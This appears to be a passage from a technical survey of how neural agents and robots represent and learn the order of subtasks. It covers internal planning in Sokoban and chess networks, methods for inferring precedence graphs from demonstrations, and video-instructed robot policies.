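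Jacobson and Xue tested ZALT in a three-dimensional maze with locked doors. The agent had to collect two coloured diamonds and put them in a barrel in a set order. Each door needed two keys, which the agent could use in either order. The system learned from 18 successful and 120 failed demonstrations. On 18 new pairs of starting point and goal, it succeeded 55% of the time, while the best of four other methods succeeded 6% of the time. When Jacobson and Xue replaced the prediction network with a plain search for any connected chain of hubs, success fell to zero. The plain search tried impossible routes, such as opening the blue lock with the red key.

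The maze therefore tests whether an agent can respect an order that the goal requires. Choosing which key to fetch first would test free ordering, but Jacobson and Xue don't report which key the agent chose or whether its choice saved any steps.

### Looking for future steps inside a network

Researchers can also look for planning in a network's internal activity. The best evidence comes from studies of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These networks learned by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or a built-in model of the game.

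Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the agent's observation of the board. They also saw the agent plan a route, find that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one. They could steer the agent's behaviour by editing its internal plan.

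Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that it stores its plan in certain groups of internal values, which they call path channels. These are laid out like the board, and a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and cuts back those that run into obstacles.

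They then tested whether the network depends on this stored plan. At each step, they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match that number, reduced it by 41.3%. They also edited the channels for box and agent movements, which made the agent take an alternative action in 88.1% of cases.

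Taufeeque and colleagues found that when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the later push in a long-term channel. The short-term channel for that push becomes active only after the earlier push is complete. The network therefore represents the order of the two pushes as well as their paths. They also found path channels in four other networks that they trained separately.

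The evidence from networks trained by imitation is weaker. The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a network that learned to reproduce the choices of a slower search program playing against itself. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found signs of look-ahead in this family of networks. It also describes 2025 work by Sandmann and colleagues on puzzles with a single winning move. The middle layers of a smaller network often found that move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. An intervention on the network restored most of the lost wins. Finding future steps inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network will act on them.

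Razlighi and colleagues looked for future moves in their chess model, which also learned by imitation. The model had to draw only its own next move, but they trained probes on its internal activity to find the squares of the opponent's reply and the model's following move. These probes scored 47.8% and 47.1% respectively on average precision, which measures how highly they rank the correct squares. Probes that instead received a description of the board and the correct first move scored 40.9% and 41.4%. The internal activity therefore contains modestly more information about later moves than that description does, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose its move.

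A related model draws the expected continuation as well as its next move, but the drawn continuation seems not to affect its choice of move. When Razlighi and colleagues forced it to draw either the opponent's strongest answer or a weak one, its first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. After a wrong first move, it drew the opponent's best reply only 28.6% of the time, compared with 51.4% after a correct one, and the replies it drew tended to make its mistakes look good.

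Written explanations can also mislead, because a fluent plan followed by a sensible action doesn't show that the plan produced the action. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses. In one example, the model made an optimal move after saying that a board with six empty squares had only one.

None of these findings carries over easily to the plan-vector agents. The Sokoban networks keep a plan in memory from one move to the next, and they run their layers three times before each move. The Craft World policy of Devin and colleagues is a small network that runs its layers once per step and has no such memory. It could still learn to order subtasks well, but it would have to work out which subtask to pursue again at every step.

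## Learning which orderings matter

An agent with order-free plan vectors has to learn the necessary orders during training, because its instructions don't contain them. Other systems compare several demonstrations of a task to work out which orders are necessary and which are habit. They usually store the necessary orders as a *precedence graph*, which has a node for each subtask and an arrow from A to B if the agent must finish A before starting B. If no chain of arrows connects two subtasks, the agent may do them in either order.

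### Seven graphs for one demonstration

Suppose an expert chops a tree (T), builds a house (H) and breaks a rock (R), in that order. The order of each of the three pairs of subtasks may or may not be required, which gives eight combinations. These produce only seven distinct graphs, because if T must precede H and H must precede R, then T must precede R even without an arrow from T to R.

| Required order | Sequences it allows |
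|---|---|
| None | All six |
| T before H | THR, TRH, RTH |
| T before R | THR, TRH, HTR |
| H before R | THR, HTR, HRT |
| T before both H and R | THR, TRH |
| Both T and H before R | THR, HTR |
| T before H before R | THR |

The rules of Craft World require only that T come before H on a map without logs, but the recording is consistent with every row. The number of candidate graphs grows quickly with the number of subtasks, from 40 for one demonstration of four subtasks to 357 for one of five.

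In *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments*, Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues (2007) give two reasons why one subtask may come before another in a recording. The task may require that order, as when someone has to open a fridge before taking something out. Or the subtasks may be independent, and a person who can't do both at once has to start with one of them.

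*Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) applies the same distinction to a robot with three arms. One operator records the demonstrations and can control only two arms at a time, so some steps come later just because an arm was busy. The annotations list the necessary orderings separately from which arms each step uses. A scheduler can then retime the recording and relax the orderings that only reflected the operator's limits.

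### Keeping an order until a demonstration breaks it

Pardowitz and colleagues start with the strictest graph, which treats everything about the first demonstration's order as necessary. They then remove each constraint that a later demonstration breaks. If R is the set of ordered pairs in the current graph and R_D the set of ordered pairs in the new demonstration, the update is

R_new = R ∩ R_D

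They tested this rule with a person laying a table four times.

| Demonstration | Order shown | Constraints left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plate, fork, cup | Plate before fork before cup |
| 2 | Plate, fork, cup | The same |
| 3 | Fork, plate, cup | Plate and fork before cup |
| 4 | Cup, fork, plate | None |

The fourth order is the reverse of the first, so those two demonstrations would have been enough. Variety matters more than quantity here. If a demonstrator orders two independent subtasks at random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that five demonstrations all show the same order and leave a false constraint in the graph. If the demonstrator puts the plate down first 95% of the time, there is about a 70% chance that even seven demonstrations all show the plate going down first.

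Starting with the strictest graph is cautious. Pardowitz and colleagues want a household robot to be able to do the task safely after one demonstration, and the order it saw is known to work. If the user later finds the robot too rigid, they can demonstrate another order that works, which proves that the first was unnecessary. Demonstrations can't prove that an order is necessary, because even if they all follow it, an order nobody has shown might also work.

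If the vision system confuses two steps even once, or the demonstrator makes a mistake, the rule permanently discards a necessary constraint. Dreher and Asfour (2024), in *Learning Symbolic and Subsymbolic Temporal Task Constraints from Bimanual Human Demonstrations*, criticise early precedence methods for depending on perfect data in this way.

### Giving each set of rules a probability

A program can tolerate errors better if it keeps many possible sets of rules and gives each a probability. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) does this with linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Each candidate specification combines clauses of three kinds:

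- *Always*: G(a) means that a holds throughout the run, for example that the robot never hits anything.
- *Eventually*: F(b) means that b becomes true at some point, for example that the house gets built.
- *Before*: ¬b U a means "not b until a", for example no house until a tree has come down.

The last two kinds can depend on a starting condition. For example, a dessert spoon has to go on the table only if the menu includes dessert.

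Shah and colleagues use Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, but to infer specifications instead of goals. They try three priors over the possible orders. The first allows only a single fixed sequence. The second puts the subtasks in a random sequence and cuts it into chains, with a 30% probability of a cut after each subtask. The order matters within each chain but not between chains. The third builds trees, in which a subtask must precede everything on the branches below it.

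None of these priors covers all seven graphs for the tree, house and rock. The first allows only the strictest, the second allows five, and the third allows six. The third excludes "both T and H before R" because no subtask in a tree-shaped graph can have two independent predecessors. Such constraints are common in assembly work. For example, a worker can install a battery and a circuit board in either order but has to install both before closing the case.

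The likelihood favours stricter specifications. A stricter specification allows fewer runs, so a run is less likely to satisfy it by chance. If a demonstration satisfies two candidates, the one with more clauses has a likelihood that is twice as high for each extra clause. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), which uses the same inference, calls this the size principle.

The effect is easy to calculate with the second prior. The table covers the case where every demonstration shows the order THR. It leaves out the specifications that this order breaks, because their probabilities become negligible.

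| Required order | Prior | After 1 demonstration | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 8% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Any one of the three single constraints | 7% each | 12% each | 5% each | 1% each |
| T before H before R | 8% | 56% | 85% | 96% |

Each time the demonstrator repeats an order, the program assigns a higher probability to that order being necessary, even if the demonstrator is only following a habit. A fourth demonstration in the order RTH would make "T before H" by far the most probable requirement.

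Some bonus for strictness is necessary. When Shah and colleagues tried a likelihood that scored all satisfied specifications equally, it tended to select simple ones that contained little information about the task. But their bonus is too large for long chains. If demonstrators chose at random among the allowed sequences, the order THR would be six times as likely under the strictest graph as under no constraints. The doubling rule makes it eight times as likely, because it counts "T before R" as separate evidence although it follows from the other two constraints. For a chain of eight subtasks, the ratio should be 40,320 to 1, but the rule gives about 268 million to 1.

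The rule also ignores how much effort an order took. Shah and colleagues say that the true likelihood depends on the surroundings and the demonstrator, and they use the number of clauses as a substitute that doesn't require knowing either. A program with a map could also treat an order that took extra effort as evidence that the order was necessary, much as inverse planning does with detours.

In simulated tests, an agent had to visit five points, three of them in a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the correct specification was among the five most probable under both the second and third priors. When the agent could visit the points in any order, ten demonstrations were enough to make the correct specification the most probable.

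### The fork and the spoon

Shah and colleagues also tested the method on people laying a real dinner table. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces: two plates, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The correct specification required that the wrists never come too close to a centrepiece and that every piece the meal called for reach its place. It also required the dinner plate to be placed before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl, because these three pieces were stacked in some settings.

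With the chain prior, the correct specification was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior, the most probable specification after all 71 demonstrations had one extra requirement, that the fork be placed before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke that order. The counterexample rule would have dropped the requirement at the first of them.

The mistake arises partly because the method tolerates errors. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation cancels the support of four demonstrations that satisfy the specification. This keeps the method from rejecting a real constraint because of an occasional recording error, but it can also make the method treat a strong habit as a rule that people sometimes break.

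This can't be the whole explanation, since the penalty was the same with both priors. The tree prior also favours longer chains and allows 4,782,969 arrangements of eight subtasks, compared with 394,353 for the chain prior. The program estimated the probabilities from only 10,000 samples, so it may never have tried the correct arrangement.

Shah and colleagues consider extra constraints less serious than reversed ones, because a robot that obeys them still does the task correctly. The finished table would look the same, but a robot that has learned to place the fork before the spoon might needlessly fail to put out the spoon when it can't find the fork.

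The extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019, published in a journal in 2023), describes a program that can also learn from runs labelled unacceptable, which provide evidence that successful runs can't. If a person does A then B and calls it acceptable, then does B then A and calls it unacceptable, the labels are direct evidence that A must come before B. If both runs are acceptable, the program will very probably reject that constraint. However, someone has to do the task wrongly on purpose or record real failures, and a failed run may have failed for a reason other than its order.

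### Evidence from the objects

Someone watching a cook make fruit salad can tell from one demonstration that the apples don't have to be chopped before the oranges, because the two steps involve different objects. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) combines this kind of evidence with the observed order so that a robot can recover a precedence graph from a few demonstrations.

In TaPeR, a step is the moment when a hand or tool gains or gives up control of an object, such as when a person picks up a cup or puts it down. The program finds these steps using the procedure from *SparTa* (Röfer, Heppert and Valada, 2026), which tracks how objects are connected and matches similar events across demonstrations.

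For each pair of steps i and j, TaPeR first computes a temporal probability. Suppose i came before j in k of n demonstrations. The program assumes that demonstrators have a fixed but unknown tendency to do i first, with every value equally likely at the start. It then calculates the probability that this tendency is greater than one half:

T = 1 − I(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function at ½, which gives the probability that the tendency is below one half. If all n demonstrations agree, the formula reduces to T = 1 − (½)^(n+1), so T is 0.75 after one demonstration, 0.875 after two, 0.9375 after three and 0.97 after four. If one of four demonstrations shows the opposite order, T is only 0.81.

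T measures whether people tend to do one step first, not whether they must. In 67 of 71 demonstrations, the fork and spoon come in the same order, so T is within a trillionth of 1. Relying on the temporal evidence alone would therefore lead to the same mistake as the tree prior.

TaPeR multiplies T by a weight that depends on the objects. The weight is 1 if a person picks up an object in the first step and puts it down in the second, or picks up a tool and then uses it to take hold of something else. For example, someone has to pick up tongs before moving sausages with them. Most other pairs that begin with picking something up get a weight of 0.05.

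If the first step puts an object down, the weight depends on whether that object's position helps to predict where the next object goes. The program compares how much the positions vary across demonstrations. If a spoon always ends up in the same place relative to a plate, but in varying places relative to a jug, the plate counts as relevant to placing the spoon and the jug doesn't. An irrelevant object gets a weight close to zero.

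TaPeR then compares the weighted score C with the score C′ for the opposite order:

C* = C × (2C / (C + C′) − 1)²

If the two orders have equal scores, the result is zero. The next table shows two pairs of steps after two demonstrations that agree.

| First step, second step | T | Score with object evidence, C | After comparison with the opposite order, C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cup, put down cup | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.85 |
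| Pick up apple, pick up orange | 0.875 | 0.044 | 0.02 |

TaPeR deletes any arrow whose probability is below 0.2, so it drops the false constraint that the apple must come before the orange. Without the object evidence, that constraint would have had a probability of 0.49, and TaPeR would have kept it.

TaPeR then turns these scores into a graph. It lowers the probability of a direct arrow between two steps if a strong path already connects them through other steps, and removes the weakest arrows. If the arrows form a loop, which would make the task impossible, it cuts the loop at its weak arrows. If several are about equally weak, it cuts them all instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For each step, it then removes incoming arrows that are much weaker than the strongest one, recalculates, and repeats until the graph stops changing. Finally, it deletes most direct arrows that only repeat what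 a longer path already requires.

### When the object evidence helps

Röfer and colleagues tested TaPeR on 16 existing tasks of up to four steps and on eight new ones averaging 9.6 steps. In one new task, a person made three coffees, put them on a tray and moved the tray. The coffees could be made in any order, but the tray could be moved only after all three were on it.

Each graph's score is its F1, which combines the share of inferred arrows that are correct with the share of the true graph's arrows that the program found. If the true graph has ten arrows and the program finds all ten plus two false ones, F1 is 0.91. With four false ones, it is 0.83.

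When Röfer and colleagues chose demonstrations that favoured similar orders, TaPeR scored 0.92 on the new tasks and the counterexample rule scored 0.82. The object evidence let TaPeR drop habitual orders even when no demonstration had broken them. TaPeR also did better with two or three demonstrations in varied orders, but with more of them the counterexample rule scored higher and more consistently. That rule drops an order after a single contradiction, while TaPeR weighs the contradiction with other evidence.

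Röfer and colleagues tried to get both advantages by using the counterexample rule as TaPeR's temporal evidence. This combination helped very little with varied demonstrations and did considerably worse when the orders varied too little.

TaPeR was more robust to recognition errors than the counterexample rule. When similar steps had a 30% chance of being confused, TaPeR's score on the varied demonstrations fell by 0.07, while the counterexample rule's fell by 0.20. This difference is expected if a false counterexample can permanently delete a real constraint.

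With the published settings, though, TaPeR can never learn some constraints. A pair with a weight of 0.05 can score at most 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.2 however many demonstrations agree. Suppose a cleaner always puts out a warning sign before picking up a mop. The sign doesn't hold or guide the mop, so TaPeR will discard the order. The eight new tasks mostly involve moving objects to or with one another, which suits this weighting.

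Spatial evidence can also support an ordering that is only a habit. In an example from Röfer and colleagues, a plate's position shows where the cutlery should go, so the plate might have to come first. But in the fourth demonstration of Pardowitz and colleagues, the person placed the fork before the plate and still laid the table correctly. The fork's position also shows where the plate should go. A fixed distance between two objects is little evidence of which has to come first, so the inferred order still depends on what demonstrators usually do.

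Röfer and colleagues also ran three of the learned graphs on a real robot, which could carry out tasks in different allowed orders. They report no success rates and say the simple controller was sensitive to where the objects were.

### Preferences and alternative plans

A program can learn a habit without treating it as compulsory. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) represents a task as a network of states with a probability on each transition. The transitions show which orders are possible, and the probabilities show which ones experts prefer. "Fork first" could have a probability of 94% while "spoon first" remained valid. A robot could then follow the usual order by default and switch to another if the fork was missing.

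Some rules don't fit a precedence graph. Suppose a worker has to lay three tight-fitting planks side by side. The worker can go left to right or right to left, but the middle plank won't fit if it goes in last. It must therefore come before at least one of the others, and arrows between pairs of planks can't express that. If the robot sees one correct demonstration in each direction, the counterexample rule deletes every constraint, and the robot could then leave the middle plank until last.

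In *Unified Learning of Temporal Task Structure and Action Timing for Bimanual Robot Manipulation*, Dreher, Dormanns and colleagues (2026) keep such alternatives separate. Their program finds every combination of relations without contradictions and ranks the combinations by how well they match the demonstrations. Each combination arranges the whole task, so the robot doesn't have to merge two valid plans into a graph that also allows invalid ones.

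Dreher and colleagues also replace "before" with the 13 possible relations between two time intervals that James Allen defined, such as one overlapping the other or happening during it. A robot that pours milk with one hand has to hold the bowl with the other, and a precedence graph can't represent that the two actions happen at the same time. The researchers also learn how long each action takes and how far apart in time the actions are. On a dataset of people using both hands, the resulting plans were closer in timing to the human demonstrations than the single most typical demonstration was.

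### What the methods need in advance

All of these methods have to recognise the same subtask in different recordings before they can compare its position. They differ in how much of that work a person has to do.

| Method | What people supply besides demonstrations | An order that every demonstration shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample rule | A library of basic actions and ways to describe objects and their relations | Stays in the graph |
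| Bayesian specification inference | A list of subtasks, a test for when each is complete, a list of possible "always" rules, and a prior over orders | Becomes more probable with each demonstration |
| TaPeR | Three-dimensional positions and orientations of identified objects | Stays mainly if the objects are related |

Pardowitz and colleagues recorded people in a kitchen full of sensors. A task with three to five objects produced about 250 to 300 features, most of them irrelevant, which made it hard to tell whether two actions were the same subtask. Their program gave more weight to features that recurred in demonstrations of the task but were rare in other tasks. It also gave extra weight to relations that people mentioned as they worked, such as the fork being to the right of the plate.

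Shah and colleagues give their program a list of tests, such as "the fork is in its correct position", and it only has to find out which conditions matter and in what order. It can't discover a subtask that is missing from the list. *Differentiable Task Graph Learning* (2024) works with videos of people following procedures, but it also starts from sequences of key steps and looks for the graph that makes those sequences most likely.

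TaPeR doesn't need names for the subtasks, but it needs more than a camera image. In the robot tests, it read each object's position from a printed marker. TaPeR also has no step for changes that don't alter which objects are connected, such as an oven heating up, so it can't learn that the oven has to be hot before the muffins go in. Robots that take a video as their instruction need less preparation, but their training may teach them to treat the order in the video as intended.

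## Robots instructed by video

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using videos of people to instruct robot models far larger than the networks trained in Craft World. There are two main kinds of these models. A *vision-language-action model* is a network already trained on images and text, which engineers train further to output motor commands. A *world-action model* usually starts as a video generator, and it predicts both the robot's actions and what its cameras will show next. Both kinds normally follow a written instruction, and the newer systems also take a video of the task. Roboticists call this *in-context learning* because the robot gets the task from its input, without any change to the network's weights.

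A video is easy to record, but it includes details that may not matter to the task. If a person picks up a mug by its handle and puts it to the right of a plate, the robot might need to copy the grip, the position, both or neither. *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple* (Li, Han et al., 2026) calls this uncertainty about which features of a demonstration to follow *prompt ambiguity*. The paper's system, SimpleICL, deals with it by adopting a fixed convention and building the training data around that convention.

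### How the video enters the policy

Li and colleagues started from a video generator with 5 billion parameters and added a network with 1 billion parameters that outputs the robot's next 32 actions. A pretrained encoder turns the demonstration video into a long sequence of vectors, each describing a small part of it. To summarise this sequence at a fixed size, they use 128 *context tokens*, which are vectors that the network learns in training. Each token gathers information from the video by *cross-attention*:

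w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √n) / (sum over m of exp(q_i · k_m / √n))

c_i = sum over j of w_ij v_j

The network computes a vector q_i of length n from context token i, and vectors k_j and v_j from video vector j. The product q_i · k_j is large when that part of the video matches what the network has learned to associate with the token. The weights w_ij add up to one for each token, so its output c_i is a weighted average of the vectors v_j. For example, most of a token's weight might fall on the moment a hand touches an object.

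Four layers of cross-attention produce 128 vectors, regardless of the video's length. The policy takes these vectors in through further cross-attention, together with the written instruction and the state of the arm.

The summary is an average, so it loses the order of events unless each video vector also carries some information about when its moment occurred. But the encoder does receive the middle of the recording, whereas Devin and colleagues' encoder for plan vectors received only the first and last frames.

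### What to follow and what to ignore

Li and colleagues list four things a robot should take from the video and three kinds of variation it should ignore. Plan vectors imply a different division.

| Feature of the demonstration | SimpleICL | Order-free plan vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action, such as pressing or grasping | Follow | Follow if it changes the final frame |
| Which object the person handles | Follow | Follow the type of object |
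| Which steps the person takes, and in what order | Follow the steps and their order | Follow the steps in any order |
| Where the hand grips an object | Follow | Not represented |
| Where the objects are | Ignore | Ignore |
| Speed, reaching habits, exact angle of the grasp | Ignore | Ignore |
| Lighting, background, unrelated objects | Ignore | Ignore |

The main disagreement is about whether the order of actions matters. Li and colleagues hold that picking up a banana and then an apple means something fundamentally different from picking up the apple first. With plan vectors, recordings of the two sequences would represent the same task if both fruits ended up in the same basket.

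Like the counterexample rule after one demonstration, assuming that a person intended the order of their actions is cautious but can make a robot needlessly rigid. If the person took the apple first only because it was closer, the robot will still take the apple first everywhere.

Li and colleagues write that their definition "logically eliminates intent ambiguity", but it does so by stipulating which goal the robot should infer. The video is still consistent with several goals. Some of the definition's boundaries are also arbitrary. The place where a hand grips a mug counts as part of the task, but the angle of the grasp doesn't, and a difference in position changes the task only if it is extreme. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some jobs would require the robot to match the person's speed, but they treat speed as noise for now.

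### Teaching the convention through pairs

SimpleICL has to learn these rules from pairs, each consisting of a human video and a robot run of the same task. Whatever the video and the run have in common therefore becomes part of the task.

To make the network attend to the action, Li and colleagues recorded different tasks in the same scene. In one pair, the person and the robot press a soap dispenser. In another, they pick up the same dispenser and put it on a tray. Other pairs use the same objects in opposite orders. The grip always matches within a pair but varies between pairs. They also varied the features that the robot should ignore while keeping the task the same, recording people with bare hands and with coloured gloves and changing the lighting and camera angle in the video.

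They also paired videos with robot runs from slightly different scenes, with the objects moved or the background objects swapped. This *cross-group pairing* needs almost no extra recording, since one video can go with several robot runs. With one robot, they could produce up to 3,000 pairs in a working day.

The effect of cross-group pairing shows up only when the scene changes. On the original layouts, SimpleICL had a success rate of 0.81 with cross-group pairing and 0.80 without it. When the target object was in a different place than in the video, the rate was 0.79 with pairing and 0.51 without. Without cross-group pairing, the robot copied the person's trajectory and reached for the place where the object had been in the video. Training had not penalised this, because the object had been in nearly the same place in both members of every pair.

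### How much the video helps

Li and colleagues tested SimpleICL on eight real tasks that were not in its training data, such as wiping a plate, pulling out a drawer and serving tea. They compared it with two models that follow written instructions: Fast-WAM, a world-action model of similar design, and π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model.

| Setting | SimpleICL | Fast-WAM | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
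| Easy: the scene allows one task, done in one way | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Medium: the scene allows several tasks | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Hard: the task itself can be done in several ways | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The video made almost no difference in the easy setting, where the scene left only one thing to do. In the hard setting, the robot might face two plates and have to wipe the one that the person in the video wiped. Fast-WAM's success rate was about half what it was in the easy setting, and π0.5's was slightly less than half. This is about what we would expect from robots that could wipe a plate but had to guess which one. SimpleICL therefore most likely did better because the video showed which plate to wipe, and a more specific written instruction might have closed part of the gap.

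Li and colleagues also trained a version of SimpleICL without the video, so their simulated tests measure how much the video helps. On seven new tasks, SimpleICL succeeded 66% of the time with the video and 26% without. On scenes that combined familiar tasks, the rates were 72% and 62%. The demonstrator was the same type of robot as the one doing the task, so these tests don't measure how well the system interprets a human hand's movements.

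SimpleICL was also trained to predict future video frames. When Li and colleagues removed this training, its success rate on the new tasks fell to 18%, lower than the rate without any video. Predicting the outcome of a demonstration may force the network to extract information from the demonstration that it would not extract by predicting actions alone.

On familiar tasks, a video may do little more than indicate which trained behaviour the robot should use. *RoboDemo*, the system with separate memories for the plan and the robot's progress, offers some evidence. When Ma and colleagues replaced its human videos with recordings of similar robot runs from the training data, success on familiar tasks barely changed (90.0%, compared with 89.5%). In *JEPA-ICL* (2026), the video raised success by 8.0 percentage points on familiar tasks. It added 6.5 points on new tasks, but only after the robot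 had trained on ten demonstrations of each.

*Entangle* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for reducing a demonstration to a task identifier, so that the robot can only recall what it did in training. To carry out an unfamiliar procedure, the robot has to track how the interaction unfolds.

### Order is easier to learn than grip

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of their convention the network needs special data to learn. They trained versions whose data did not vary one feature within a scene or for an object, then measured how often the robot did what the person in the video had done. The averages over three test cases are:

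| Feature | Data varied the feature | Data did not vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 89% | 82% |
| Order | 96% | 94% |
| Grip | 82% | 49% |

Each grip test offered two options, such as the handle or the body of a cup, so a score of 49% is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that the network can by itself separate order from the scene, but needs training data that shows different grips on the same object.

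The result for order is limited because the network could still reduce its training loss by using the order shown in the video. Each training scene had a single order, but orders could differ between scenes, and the person and robot in each pair followed the same order. Nobody tested what the network learns from pairs in which the person and robot follow different orders. Such pairs would teach it that order doesn't matter.

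The comparison with grip may not be quite fair either. The order tests used snacks, cups and bags that the robot had never seen, so it had no habitual order for them. The grip tests seem to have used objects for which it had learned one particular grip, and that habit could interfere with following the video. Grip is also harder to see than the order of two large movements, because a few centimetres on a cup take up little of the image.

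### Following the video step by step

Other systems follow the demonstrated order by design. In *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks*, a vision-language model divides the recorded demonstration into subtasks, using one video frame per second and the width of the gripper. For each subtask, the robot moves its wrist camera until the object looks as it did in a chosen frame, then repeats the recorded motion. The robot succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials across four tasks. In one task, it sorted two toy strawberries into buckets and always started with the one that came first in the demonstration, although it could have started with either.

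Replay needs very little data. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught a robot 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, using less than 24 hours of demonstrator time. In a smaller comparison, their method did better with three demonstrations per task than the alternatives did with 50. Each task was a single interaction, such as opening an oven door. For longer tasks, they leave the order of the interactions to a separate planner.

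The robot in *DexStitch* (2026) follows the order of skills in a human video but can adapt its movements to the scene instead of replaying those in the video. A classifier turns the video into a sequence of skills the robot already has. The policy receives only the current skill and the next one, and moves on when it has consistently predicted the next skill for several steps. This procedure gives the robot no way to skip a skill that somebody else has already completed or to do a later one first.

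In *HOST*, the robot first estimates its progress through the demonstrated task, then predicts what its own cameras should show as the next part of the video unfolds, and finally works out the actions that would produce those images. The robot measures progress by what has happened in the task rather than by elapsed time, which avoids the weakness of the percentage matching in CASE. Compared with points that people marked by hand, matching by elapsed time was off by 7.9% of the task on average, and matching by progress was off by 0.6%.

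The benefit on new tasks was large:

| What the robot receives and predicts | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| The whole video | 21% |
| The part of the video at the same elapsed time | 29% |
| The part at the same progress | 45% |
| The part at the same progress, with predictions that follow the video's next part | 62% |

For comparison, the best of three models trained further on 50 robot demonstrations of each new task succeeded 56% of the time. When a person moved an object during the run, the robot's success rate fell by only nine percentage points.

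The 21% for the whole video suggests that a robot can receive a complete demonstration and still make poor use of it. It doesn't show that SimpleICL's fixed summary is a mistake, because the tasks, robots and training data were different.

This system represents progress as a single number from 0 to 1, which suits a procedure with a fixed order. But if a robot did the last of three independent subtasks first, no number would correctly describe its progress. Better tracking of a video can therefore make it harder to reorder subtasks.

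### Working out the intention before acting

A robot could also form an explicit idea of what the demonstrator was trying to do, then act on it. The system in *ICLR* (in-context imitation learning with visual reasoning, not the conference) represents an intention as a path of five points on the camera image, which show where the gripper will be between now and the end of the task. In a cluttered scene, the first movements towards two objects can look the same, but the path also shows where the gripper goes afterwards. The demonstrations include these paths, and the network learns to draw one before each action.

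The best version succeeded 54% of the time on average across 18 unseen simulated tasks, compared with 16% for an otherwise similar network without paths. Success reached only 30% when the network learned to draw its own paths but the demonstrations contained none, so marking the intention in the demonstration seems to matter a great deal.

Drawing a path at run time may matter much less. In the published results, the version that scored 54% learned to draw paths in training but skipped this step when it did the task. The version that drew a path before every action scored 33%. A poor path can mislead the policy, so learning to predict an intention may be more useful than stating one before each move.

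Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *See Once, Then Act*, train their model to identify the expert's actions in the video as well as predict the robot's own. A network that sees the expert's earlier actions in training can often guess the next one from those alone. To keep the model from ignoring the video in this way, they have it predict a whole series of actions at once, and they hide random parts of the video so that it has to understand the rest. They trained it on 892,911 pairs, about a tenth of them made by turning human videos into simulated robot runs. They report improvements of more than 30% on unseen simulated tasks and more than 38% on real ones.

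### When the video and the words disagree

Most of these robots receive a written instruction as well as a video. If the two agree, we can't tell from a good result which one the robot used. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend changing only the demonstration and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes appropriately.

*Any2Act* (November 2026) reports a test of this kind. Five different demonstrations of the same task led to almost the same prediction error, while a demonstration of another task raised it by 59%. The policy's predictions therefore depended on the task demonstrated and little on the particular recording. In a second test, on a real robot, some demonstrations contradicted the instruction, for example by showing a different object or order. The robot followed the instructed order in 96.3% of trials when the demonstration matched the instruction, but in only 14% and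 32% of trials on the two tasks where order mattered when the demonstration contradicted it.

*JEDI* (2026), published a month earlier, describes a robot that tends to resolve the conflict the other way. The robot compresses demonstrations into a short code. When the instruction specified an order and the demonstrations showed the opposite, it completed the task in the instructed order in 78.8% of runs. When the instruction didn't mention an order, it followed the demonstrated one in 84.1% of simulated runs. A version that learned its compression only by predicting actions did so in 52.2%, about the rate expected from choosing between two orders at random.

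Both robots can infer the order of steps from a demonstration, but they differ in how much weight they give it. JEDI's behaviour is probably more convenient, because the user can let the video fill in whatever the words leave open and correct it with a sentence. Any2Act's behaviour would suit someone who gives a vague label and expects the video to supply the details. If users don't know which kind of robot they have, it could easily do the steps in the wrong order.

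### Demonstrations for language models

General-purpose language models can now control a robot arm directly, without any robot-specific training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose each position for a simulated robot's grippers from camera images. The model succeeded in 22.5% of runs on 42 tasks, a higher average success rate than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the benchmark's public ranking.

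Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model a demonstration did not help it. They selected 340 combinations of task and layout and gave the model one successful run from a different layout. Its success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with images and gripper positions from the run, and 12.9% with a written description of the run.

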